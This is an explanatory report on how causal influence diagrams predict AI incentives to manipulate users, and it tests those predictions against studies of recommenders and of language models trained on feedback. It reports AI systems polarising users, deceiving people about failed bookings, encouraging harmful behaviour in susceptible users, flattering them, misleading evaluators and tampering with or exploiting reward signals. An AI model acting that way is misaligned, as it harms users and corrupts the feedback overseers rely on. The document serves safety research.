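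This works in a first version of the game, where the agent can choose an opponent with a plain longsword or one with a flashier, more expensive sword. The player knows at the start that the two swords are equally good. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the player's ranking of the two. If that ranking were held at its original value, the player would buy the cheaper sword after either match, so the agent would gain nothing from choosing the misleading match.

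In the second version, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is no better than the longsword, but players use it differently, so watching an opponent wield it also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. Now the match changes two things together, the player's ranking of the items and their knowledge of the game. With invented prices of 5 for the longsword and 20 for the mace, two models of purchases fit everything the agent can observe:

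| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's knowledge | Does this occur? | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if knowledge decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | original | longsword skills | yes | 5 | 5 |
| mace | mace overrated | mace skills | yes | 20 | 20 |
| mace | held at original | mace skills | never | 5 | 20 |

The objective depends on the last row, which has no data. If the agent learns the model in which knowledge is the deciding factor, it will keep matching new players against maces. That model uses knowledge as a proxy for ranking, which is accurate in every case the agent has seen.

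Armstrong and Gorman describe how an agent might estimate the missing figure. Let $R_0$ be the original ranking, $R$ the ranking after the match, $U$ the actual purchase and $U^c$ the counterfactual one. For each match $\pi$, the agent sets

$$P(U^c = u \mid \pi,\, R_0 = r_0) := P(U = u \mid \pi,\, R = r_0).$$

The right-hand side is calculated from players who played the match and still ended up with the ranking $r_0$. No player ends up with $r_0$ after a mace match, so the formula is undefined in that case and the agent has to extrapolate.

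A few exceptions in the data might make the harm worse. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are, and so keeps the original ranking, but buys the mace for its looks. The agent could then base its treatment of every player on what this artist did. Artistic taste affects both the ranking and the purchase, so it needs its own node in the diagram. Selecting players who kept the original ranking picks out the artists, whereas setting an ordinary player's ranking to its original value would not give that player an artist's taste.

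They conclude that when the two variables share information, the manipulation will generally persist or the agent's behaviour will become unpredictable. They propose instead basing the counterfactual on a random future event, which is independent of the agent's current actions. This avoids the problem for some designs but cannot protect a player's ranking, because the match itself changes it.

### Holtman's replies and what remains in dispute

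A developer of the incentive framework agreed in a comment on the post that a variable without a control incentive is not safe from the agent's influence. The developers had already adopted the longer name "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish the concept from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than ordinary side effects, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The developer accepted that there might be subtleties.

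Koen Holtman, who had proposed similar agent designs, gave a more favourable assessment in several comments. He accepted that the predicted-clicks objective does not always stop manipulation. An agent can choose only from the available posts, so if all of them change people's opinions, opinions will change whichever post it picks. But he described a case in which the objective helps.

In his example, the agent picks five posts to suggest one after another, and a user who does not click on a suggestion leaves the site. Users click on a suggested cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them click on every later panda post. Working out the totals gives the following expected clicks per user:

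| Posts suggested | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An agent rewarded for actual clicks suggests pandas, while one rewarded for predicted clicks suggests cats. Holtman describes the second agent as myopic because it invests less in changing opinions than would maximise clicks. Armstrong replied that he and Holtman mainly agreed.

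Holtman was less convinced by the game. He could not tell whether the harm was supposed to be the extra purchases or the distorted ranking. He also thought the diagram was missing important arrows, including one between knowledge and ranking to represent their correlation, and a direct one from the match to purchases, since a match can affect purchases in other ways. For example, a player whose opponent stole all their possessions would buy replacements. Holtman proposed adding the missing arrows and then holding both knowledge and ranking at their original values.

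In the mace example, this removes the agent's reason to prefer either match, since players with their original ranking and knowledge would buy the same thing after either one. But it also stops rewarding the agent for teaching players anything useful. Holtman acknowledges that each additional variable treated this way makes the agent less able to increase purchases in the real world. He suggests that in practice it would be simpler to cut the agent off from the reward entirely, for example by choosing opponents at random.

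The two sides therefore agree on what the path test proves, but not on whether a designer can rely on it. Holtman treats the mace problem as a fault in the diagram that more careful modelling can correct. Armstrong and Gorman object that a counterfactual depends on every variable the designer leaves unchanged, and that designers seldom list these variables.

The table of purchases suggests two separate problems. If ranking determines purchases, an agent that matches players against maces has learned a false model, and the right experiment would correct it. If knowledge determines purchases, the model is correct, and the agent earns its reward by teaching players to use maces, with the distorted ranking as a side effect. More data on purchases would then not change the agent's behaviour, so the designer would have to decide whether a player's knowledge is fragile too.

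Holtman also doubts that a real platform could implement the predicted-clicks design accurately. The design needs a good model of each user's original opinions, but one person's clicks provide too little data to build such a model. Platforms therefore pool data from many users, which makes it hard to separate the opinions people started with from those they formed after seeing suggested posts. Carey and colleagues suggested either assuming that posts have independent effects or training the click model on users who have each seen only one post. Holtman thinks the assumption is false in practice and that training only on such users would leave too little data for good recommendations.

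### Proxies

Knowledge acts as a proxy for ranking in the mace example, which is the kind of problem that Carey and colleagues warned about. A proxy can defeat the objective even when the agent's model is perfect. Return to the original posts example, where the agent sees opinions and users click on neutral posts with probability 0.5. Suppose each partisan post has a button for following its author, 60% of readers press it whatever their opinion, and the platform values a new follower at half a click. The developers hold opinions at their original values but count followers as usual. A partisan post shown to a moderate now scores

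$$0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.6,$$

which beats the neutral post's 0.5. The agent has a control incentive on followers and none on opinions, and it converts every moderate.

If people followed an author *because* the post had changed their opinion, the effect on followers would run through the fragile variable, and a path-specific objective would ignore it. In this example the post affects followers directly, so the effect still counts. The designer can look for proxies like followers by listing every variable that still has a control incentive under the new objective, then checking which of them tend to change with the fragile variable. Treating followers as fragile too would put the neutral post ahead again, but the platform would give up any benefit from followers it had gained fairly.

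### Impact incentives

In his thesis, Carey defines a broader concept that covers side effects. It compares the value a variable takes under an optimal policy with the value it would have taken under a baseline policy. The designer chooses the baseline $\pi'$, a distance function $\delta$ and a threshold $c$. There is an *impact incentive* on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(X_\pi,\, X_{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

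Both sides have the same exogenous variables, so the comparison is between two versions of the same user. The definition as printed applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision. This appears to be a slip, because the decision could not affect such variables and the accompanying theorem is about downstream variables.

In the variant at the start of this section, let the baseline be a neutral post for everyone, and let $\delta$ be 1 if a user's two opinions differ and 0 if they match. The only optimal policy converts all the moderates, who are 70% of users, so the expected distance is 0.7. There is therefore an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.7, even though there is no control incentive.

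A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if both $X$ and some utility node are downstream of the decision. The proof is short:

- If $X$ is not downstream of the decision, every policy leaves it with the same value, so the distance is always 0.
- If no utility node is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal. The baseline is then optimal too, and its distance from itself is 0.
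- If both are downstream, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each node copies that value along the paths to $X$ and to utility. Every optimal policy chooses 1, so $X$ is 1, whereas under a baseline that always chooses 0 it would be 0.

The variant's diagram passes this test because the post affects both the later opinion and the predicted clicks. A control incentive requires a path from the decision through $X$ to utility, and any such path puts both $X$ and utility downstream of the decision. Any graph that admits a control incentive therefore also admits an impact incentive.

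Because the test is this broad, it rules out very little. Once any part of the reward depends on the decision, the graph admits an impact incentive on everything the decision can affect. Rewriting the click reward can change this only if it makes the agent indifferent between all posts. Holtman's random choice of opponents would remove the incentive in that way, but the impact would remain, just as choosing posts by coin toss still converts moderates.

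To learn more, the designer has to calculate the size of the impact in a model, and that size depends on the baseline. The table compares the variant to the two objectives from the original post's example, using the same distance function.

| Agent | Control incentive on later opinion | Impact, neutral baseline | Impact, coin-toss baseline | Impact, partisan baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, actual clicks | yes | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
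| Original example, predicted clicks | no | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Variant, predicted clicks | no | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |

With a partisan baseline, the only agent with an impact incentive is the one that leaves everyone's opinion alone, because the baseline would have converted the moderates. The first row also shows that a control incentive can exist in a particular model without an impact incentive, even though every graph that admits a control incentive also admits an impact incentive. An impact incentive measures how far optimal behaviour departs from a reference, so it indicates harm only if the reference is harmless.

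### Removing the incentive or penalising the change

A designer who worries about side effects can penalise impact directly. Carey interprets earlier proposals for such "impact measures" as ways of limiting impact incentives. If the agent maximises

$$U - \lambda\,\delta(X_\pi, X_{\pi'}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, its policy has the smallest expected impact possible for the amount of utility it achieves.

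In the variant, the partisan post leads by only 0.02 predicted clicks per user, and showing it to everyone converts 70% of users, so a penalty of 0.03 clicks per converted user is enough to make the agent choose neutral posts. If the agent were rewarded for actual clicks instead, partisan posts would lead by 0.30, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.43. Ignoring the benefits of conversion reduces the penalty needed by a factor of 15, so the two methods can work well together.

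However, the penalty brings back a control incentive on opinions, and what the agent does depends on how the designer defines the baseline. Suppose friends will persuade 20% of moderates to become partisan, and the platform has a rebuttal post that would prevent this and get as many clicks as a neutral post. If the penalty measures distance from users' original opinions, the agent shows rebuttals to keep those opinions from changing. If it measures distance from the opinions users would have had after neutral posts, the baseline includes the friends' influence. The penalty then applies to every user the agent stops from changing their mind, so the agent shows neutral posts.

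Carey thinks the choice between the two methods depends on what the designer wants to prevent. If the problem is a recommender that deliberately alters people's preferences, a path-specific objective removes that incentive and leaves users free to discover new interests. If the designer has a clear idea of how the variable should behave, a penalty may be better. For example, a platform might want its recommender to suppress content from politically motivated creators who draw users into extremism. The agent would then have to try to influence opinions, and the designer would have to be willing to say which opinions it should protect.

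Nobody can observe both a user's actual opinion and the one they would have had under another policy, so comparing the two raises the same difficulty as other cross-world counterfactuals. Carey suggests comparing the *distributions* of opinions under the two policies instead, and measuring the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An experiment could estimate both distributions by randomly assigning users to the two policies.

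But this measure can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent turned all the partisans into moderates and an equal number of moderates into partisans. The share of partisans would stay at 30% and the divergence would be zero, even though 60% of users would have changed their views. A related method, quantilisation, limits how far the agent's policy can depart from a trusted one. Carey leaves open how to express it in terms of impact incentives.

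### Whether political opinions are stable

Without a penalty, the designer has to rely on the fragile variable being stable enough that actions not aimed at it do little harm. Farquhar and colleagues think this assumption might be reasonable for political preferences, because these already withstand competing pressures.

The argument from competition is weaker for a recommender. Rival campaigns push people in different directions, so some of their influence may cancel out. The agent in the variant isn't trying to convert users, but its influence is not random, because it shows every user the same kind of post every time.

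Small effects can add up. Suppose a partisan post converts a moderate with probability only 0.01, and converted users never change back. Anyone who tested a single post would find political opinions very stable. After 100 partisan posts, however, the share of partisans would rise from 30% to 74%. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 100 posts was partisan, the share would be about 58%. A test of stability has to consider what an optimal agent would do under the proposed objective over the whole time people use the system.

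The drift in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation followed from the assumption that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues did not test their hypothesis on people. Carey cites Jiang and colleagues (2019) when he warns that recommender systems can unintentionally manipulate preferences.

An experiment that measures how many people change their minds when a person or an AI system is instructed to persuade them measures manipulability. Opinions can still be stable when this effect is large, as the puzzle box example shows. To measure stability, researchers would need a system that pursues some other goal. They could randomly assign people to neutral content, to a recommender with no control incentive on opinions, or to a system instructed to persuade. If only arguments tailored to the individual changed opinions, the third group's opinions would shift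 and the second group's would stay close to the first's. In the variant of the posts example, opinions in the second and third groups would shift equally.

Farquhar and colleagues point out, however, that anything manipulable must be unstable under *some* possible behaviour, because an agent could take the harmful action for an innocent reason. A designer can therefore use a persuasion experiment to learn which messages change minds, and look for those. If those messages also score well on the objective, the system will send them even without an incentive to persuade. Farquhar and colleagues call for more research on such incentivised side effects, and suggest that agents trained on path-specific objectives could be useful for studying them.

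### When preferences would change anyway

Path-specific objectives and impact measures both need a reference point, such as the user's original opinion or the opinion they would have had under some default. A more basic objection is that no reference point is neutral, because people's preferences change whatever a system does.

Suppose a music service is choosing 20 songs for a listener, who enjoys any pop song with probability 0.5. They enjoy a jazz song with probability 0.2 at first, but 0.8 once they have heard five jazz songs. On average, they would enjoy 13 songs if the service played only jazz and 10 if it played only pop. Judged by the listener's original preferences, an all-jazz playlist scores only 4, so a service that holds those preferences fixed plays pop and the listener never acquires the taste for jazz. Many people would consider learning to love jazz a benefit and being turned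 into a partisan a harm. Yet the diagrams for the two cases have the same shape, and in both the agent gives up some reward early on to get more reward later from a person it has changed.

Judging by the listener's later preferences doesn't determine which genre to play. The listener would prefer jazz after 20 jazz songs and would still prefer pop after 20 pop songs, so either choice looks right by the preferences that result from it.

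Impact measures have the same problem. In the posts example, a policy of neutral posts and one of partisan posts leave 70% of users with different opinions. Writing $d$ for the expected distance between the opinions that two policies lead to, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(\pi, \text{neutral}) + d(\pi, \text{partisan}) \;\geq\; 0.7$$

for any policy $\pi$. Every policy therefore has an impact of at least 0.35 relative to one of these baselines. A designer cannot avoid choosing between them by looking for a policy that has little impact on either measure.

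Defenders of the diagram approach can reply that the proof about control incentives holds for any default, so people can accept it even if they disagree about which default is right. But the proof alone does not protect users, as the partisan default showed.

They can also argue that choosing a default requires a less controversial judgement than writing a reward for opinions. The designer only has to decide which influences on opinion are acceptable, not whether moderates or partisans are right. A platform might accept the influence of showing posts in chronological order without endorsing the opinions its users end up with. People could still object to that choice, for instance because the authors who post most would have the most influence.

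Under a path-specific objective with a fixed state, the service also adapts to outside changes, so it would begin to play jazz if a friend gave the listener a taste for it. But this objective is too restrictive for a listener who wants the service to help them acquire the taste. The designer could let listeners ask for such help and reward the service for following their requests. The reward would then depend on what the listener wanted beforehand rather than on preferences the music produced. But if the service could influence what listeners asked for, there would be a path from its earlier decisions through the requests to its reward. It would then have a control incentive on requests, and the designer would have to decide whether those are fragile too.

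## Whether trained systems behave as the diagrams predict

### What would count as a test

A diagram makes a firm prediction only where a missing path rules out an incentive. If there is a path, the diagram permits an incentive but doesn't guarantee one, so it is compatible with a recommender that changes opinions to earn clicks and with one that leaves them alone. A system that steers people along an existing path is therefore weak evidence that the diagrams work. A better experiment would be to cut the path, retrain the system and check whether the steering stops. If the steering continues unchanged, the diagram may be wrong, the influence may be a side effect, or training may have produced a system that pursues something other than its reward.

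In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. In their terms, a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

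In the posts example, an agent trained on actual clicks shows moderates partisan posts. It would show them neutral posts if posts had no effect on opinions, so it exploits tampering. In the variant where the agent could not see opinions and earned predicted clicks, it would show everyone partisan posts whether or not posts affected opinions, so converting users does not count as exploiting tampering. This definition is narrower than the control incentive. It agrees with subtractive intent on all four sets of click rates used earlier to compare control incentives with intention, because it excludes the two cases where the partisan post would have been the better choice even if the user had stayed moderate.

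Few experiments have made this comparison. The path-specific and MONA experiments described earlier cut a path, and the unwanted behaviour shrank or stopped, but they used small simulations or two-step tasks. Most of the studies below left the path in place.

### Simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a causal influence diagram of a recommender that chooses articles by reinforcement learning. The recommender sees a record of recent clicks but not the user's interests, which the diagram includes as a hidden variable $\theta$. A recommendation $A$ can change those interests, which affect the later record of clicks $S$ and so the reward $R$:

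$$A_1 \to \theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_2.$$

A simulation tested whether an agent would learn to use this path, with five users ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The agent made 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on any others with probability 0.1. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

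With left-wing users, the agent learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for another quarter and mostly left-wing articles for the second half. Right-wing users got the same pattern with the sides reversed. The second quarter is the best evidence that the polarisation was not a side effect. A strongly left-wing user gives a right-wing article 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one, so once the agent has identified the user's views, its only reason to show a right-wing article is to gain later clicks. The agent also had no way to polarise the centrist, and it recommended what that user already liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users the agent had not encountered in training.

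Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their agent with random recommendations and with a simple fixed rule. They did not compare it with an agent trained on users whom no recommendation can change, which is the comparison the definition calls for. They also wrote the polarisation effect into the simulation. Their result shows that an agent can find and use such an effect, but gives no evidence about how often it occurs in real readers.

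The simulation by Carroll and colleagues, whose penalties on preference shifts were discussed earlier, comes closer to removing a path, although they drew no influence diagram. They trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the current step only and another to maximize long-term engagement. At each step, engagement depends on the user's existing preferences, which change only afterwards. A diagram of the second recommender would therefore have a path from the recommendation through the changed preferences to utility, but a diagram of the first would not.

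The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle. Users' preferences start near 130°, but users choose more predictably when their preferences are around 80° or 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those angles. The table shows total engagement per user. The lower rows score the same chosen items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations.

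| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, with items that were worthless by the users' original standards. The short-sighted recommender moved users towards the same region, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, users drifted the other way. This fits the theory, in which cutting the path removes the incentive to change users but does not rule out changing them as a side effect.

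The support is limited. A short horizon removes every reason to plan ahead, including harmless ones, so the difference between the recommenders may not come only from preferences. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with another language model, which played the user and rated the conversations. Training then made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training.

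Williams and colleagues drew no diagram, so the last column of the table is this report's interpretation of their four simulations in diagram terms. It lists what lies between the model's answer and the reward.

| Simulation | What the user brings | What the model learned | What the path runs through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | a strong wish to do something harmful | to encourage it | approval |
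| Booking | a request that fails because of a hidden error | to claim success, or to talk the user out of booking | belief about the booking, then approval |
| Advice on an action | doubt about whether to try something harmful | to leave out the drawbacks | the user's action, then approval |
| Political questions | a question that reveals an opinion | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | approval |

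The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned them too.

The advice simulation is the clearest case of steering a fragile variable. Users who take the harmful action enjoy it at first and then rate the model more highly, so the path to reward runs through the user's action. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic if applied to everyone. In therapy talk, by contrast, the conversation ends with the rating. A real user's later relapse into drug use would be a side effect, since nothing that happens after the rating affects the reward. Cutting every path through the user's later conduct would therefore not change what this model learns.

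In another therapy experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received background information implying that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not describe those users as gullible.

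Here the model both monitors and steers users, as in the earlier example of a recommender that converts only easily swayed moderates. Susceptibility affects the rating, and the background reveals it, so the graph admits a response incentive on susceptibility and a control incentive on approval. Suppose, for illustration, that harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.5. With 2% of users susceptible, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.48, while a model that can tell users apart could raise it by 0.01 by encouraging only the susceptible ones. Removing every clue to susceptibility and checking whether the harmful advice disappears would therefore test the diagram directly.

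Paths also help explain the results of attempts to fix the problem. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. In the booking simulation, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter had stopped training from rewarding one use of the path but left the path in place. Mixing in ordinary safety data did not reduce the harmful behaviour much either, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data.

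Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language often stayed about the same, and the scores did not differ from the original model's when 2% of users were susceptible. A designer who had found a response incentive on susceptibility would have known to compare the model's answers to different kinds of user.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar pattern when language models compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. In diagram terms, such an instruction is an observation. Unless it also affects the reward, an optimal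 agent could ignore it, just as it could ignore the stop button that had no connection to clicks.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the model's behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

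OpenAI did not analyse the case with a diagram, but the path is easy to draw. An answer affects how the user feels, which affects the rating, which affects the reward. OpenAI says it already considered whether users liked the answers when it set rewards, so such a path probably existed before the update. If so, the update changed only the weight of the path and left the graph the same.

The case cannot isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports no version that differed only in that signal. OpenAI also does not explain how it turned ratings into rewards. If it used a model fitted to past ratings, the reward for an answer during training did not depend on a live user's reaction. The flattery would then be like the conversions under the click model fitted to actual clicks, where the graph had no path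 but the estimates included the effect.

OpenAI's first response shows how a remedy can add a path to the diagram. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people soon regret. But satisfaction measured months later also depends on what users have come to believe, enjoy or rely on in the meantime, so rewarding it could create a control incentive on all of these, as the longer horizon did for the recommender with the updated click model.

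Users also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. When a company keeps whichever version users prefer, its choice of version is also a decision with a path through users to the company's measure of success.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such a process for a social chat product, whose engineers built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. In reinforcement learning, the model writes one reply to a fixed conversation and a reward model scores it, so no path runs through anything the user does later. But the engineers judged each new version by a one-week trial on live users, measuring how many people engaged and how much. They also switched to a different reinforcement learning method because it produced better engagement in these trials. The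 diagram of this outer process therefore contains a path through users' later behavior, which the diagram of training lacks. One version increased the amount of engagement by 18.2%, but the trials could not show whether it did so by suiting its users or by changing them.

### Deference before any training on approval

Sycophancy can also be used to test the opposite case, whether behaviour appears where the diagram has no path. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, rewards the model for predicting text that already exists. Its predictions cannot win anyone's approval, so a diagram of pretraining admits no control incentive on approval.

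In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families. Each family included a pretrained model and at least one later version of it. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence in which a speaker endorsed one of the options. The speakers varied in reliability and included a professor and a stranger who is usually wrong. In a separate test, the user objected after the model had answered.

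Every pretrained model already shifted its answer towards the claim in the prompt, and shifted it more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The pretrained models largely did not give way to objections, but every later version did.

The distinction between the two incentives helps to explain Yao and colleagues' first result, although they do not use influence diagrams. In ordinary text, a professor's statement is evidence about which answer comes next. A model that predicts text therefore has a response incentive on the statement, even without any motive to please the professor. An observer who saw only the changed answer could easily mistake this for approval-seeking.

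Models with no training on preferences also give way to objections, though this behavior looks more like a product of approval. Two of the five families include a version that had only learned to imitate example answers, and such a version has no path through a user's approval either. It may have learned this behavior from its examples, and the people who wrote them may have wanted to please others.

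Other studies disagree about the origin of this behaviour. Yao and colleagues cite one that found small pretrained models abandoning their answers about half the time when challenged, and another that found most of the increase at the stage of training on preferences. They attribute part of the disagreement to measurement, because most studies count only how often an answer changes. Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities without the added claim, $\hat a$ its preferred answer and $x$ the option that the claim endorses. The model's initial lead is

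$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x),$$

and the *push* is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. The answer switches to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose one model gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and the endorsed option 0.2, a lead of 1.1 in log probability. Another model gives its answer 0.95 and the endorsed option 0.01, a lead of 4.6. If the claim shifts both leads by 2 toward the endorsed option, only the first model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally. An experiment that cut a path and counted changed answers could mislead in the same way. The new training might make the model more confident, so that its answer changed less often, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped responding to the user.

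### Interference with the scorer

The evidence on reward inputs has a similar weakness, because it comes mostly from systems that had a path available. Denison and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models would progress from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the study used a carefully designed sequence of training tasks and found such tampering only in very rare cases.

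A model can also distort a reward input without changing any software. In the booking simulation, the user sees the model's messages but not the failed attempt to book, so a false message corrupts the information behind the rating. Williams and colleagues cite a related finding with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and programming questions. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about predictable mistakes excludes cases like these, where the answer changes the evaluator's judgement.

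A system can earn high reward and perform poorly without tampering with its reward. The twelfth version in *CharacterFlywheel* beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on conversations from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal conversations it won only 43.7%, and in the live trial the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The model could not alter the reward model during training, but its replies had shifted towards ones that the reward model scored unreliably. A designer could correctly rule out a control incentive on the reward function and still get this failure, because it occurs through the intended path from the reply to the score.

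### When training falls short of the optimum

The definitions of both incentives refer to optimal policies, but real training seldom finds one. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the optimal policy. Commercial recommenders more often use deep Q-learning, which relies on a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that deep Q-learning might learn a good, safe policy even when a policy that manipulates users would earn more reward.

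Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, where one would expect more opportunities for manipulation, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than one or two steps did. They conclude that their method was not a good enough optimiser, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. A designer who finds a path in the diagram but sees no steering in the trained system should therefore repeat the test whenever the training method improves.

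Weaker optimisation is not necessarily safer either. Carroll and colleagues also trained their far-sighted recommender on a learned, imperfect model of users. It then got less engagement from the simulated users themselves, 6.40 instead of 7.49, but it also scored worse by their original preferences, at −1.24 instead of −0.08. *CharacterFlywheel* did find it useful to limit optimisation. After the twelfth version failed, the team decided to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, and the next three versions restored the positive trend in engagement. The limit protected against errors in the reward model, but this result is not evidence about users' preferences.

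Where a diagram is missing a path, its prediction of no control incentive is well supported, because the proof covers every policy, optimal or not. The result for response incentives is weaker. It guarantees only that *some* optimal policy ignores the variable, so a trained system may still respond to an observation that is useless to it because it learned to do so and nothing in training discouraged it.

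Behaviours learned at an earlier stage of training can also outlast the objective that produced them. Yao and colleagues cite a study that found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy very early in one model's pretraining, and the same pattern unchanged in the finished model. A diagram of the final training stage would not show where such a pattern came from. Cutting a path at that stage removes the reward for a behaviour, but training will eliminate the behaviour only if some alternative scores higher. In the posts example, training on predicted clicks would eliminate it, because showing a neutral post scores higher than converting a moderate. If the two scored the same, an agent that had already learned to convert moderates could continue to do so.

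It is hard to tell what a trained system is pursuing by asking it to reason aloud. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, though it was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so these justifications may not show what the model intended.

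### How strong an incentive is

Discussing limitations at the end of his thesis, Carey acknowledges that the graphical tests address only whether an incentive is present, while much of what matters for safety depends on its strength. The GPT-4o update illustrates the difference. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $\lambda$, flattery wins when

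$$0.6 + 0.9\lambda > 1 + 0.4\lambda,$$

which means $\lambda > 0.8$. The graph is the same for every positive $\lambda$.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the kind of condition that the graph leaves out. It proves that training on a learned reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highly rated answers. For example, suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic. Training towards its top-rated answers will make the model more sycophantic if half of those answers are sycophantic, and less so if only 20% are. A developer can estimate these shares before training by sampling and scoring the model's answers.

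A trained system can also learn a behaviour that adds little to its total reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the agent learned to polarise users every time they retrained it, even though it earned about as much as a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. In the 2% experiment, if ratings ran from 0 to 1, treating susceptible users differently could add at most 0.02 to the average rating. But the gain could be large within conversations with those users, and the model learned to recognise them. A designer therefore needs to measure an incentive separately in each context, which is how the later definition of the control incentive works.

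Measuring an incentive exactly is harder because, as Carey notes, all his incentive concepts rely on cross-world comparisons. He sees this as a minor problem for someone who only wants to know from the graph whether an incentive can exist. To measure an incentive's size, he suggests either adding independence assumptions or finding new definitions that are easier to test. He mentions that Ward and colleagues have already applied a behavioural version of the control incentive to language models.

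Carey also considers possible reasons why so few experiments have used these concepts: a designer needs to know the causal structure of the environment, most advanced AI systems do not contain an explicit causal model, and data on how users change may be expensive. One reply draws on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024). Roughly, an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. If so, designers might be able to extract the diagram from the agent.

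Carey thinks this reply has limits. Real systems cope with only some changes, so they may have learned only part of the structure. Their knowledge of it may be spread over millions of weights that nobody can easily read. The theorem also covers only knowledge of what interventions would do, and an agent could have that knowledge without being able to answer the counterfactual questions that define an incentive's strength.

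His advice is to start from a particular safety problem and use the graph where it helps, rather than look for problems that fit the graph. For the GPT-4o update, the graph could have shown that the new signal gave the model an incentive to seek approval. OpenAI would then have had to measure how much flattery each weight produced, but its release process at the time included no test for sycophancy.
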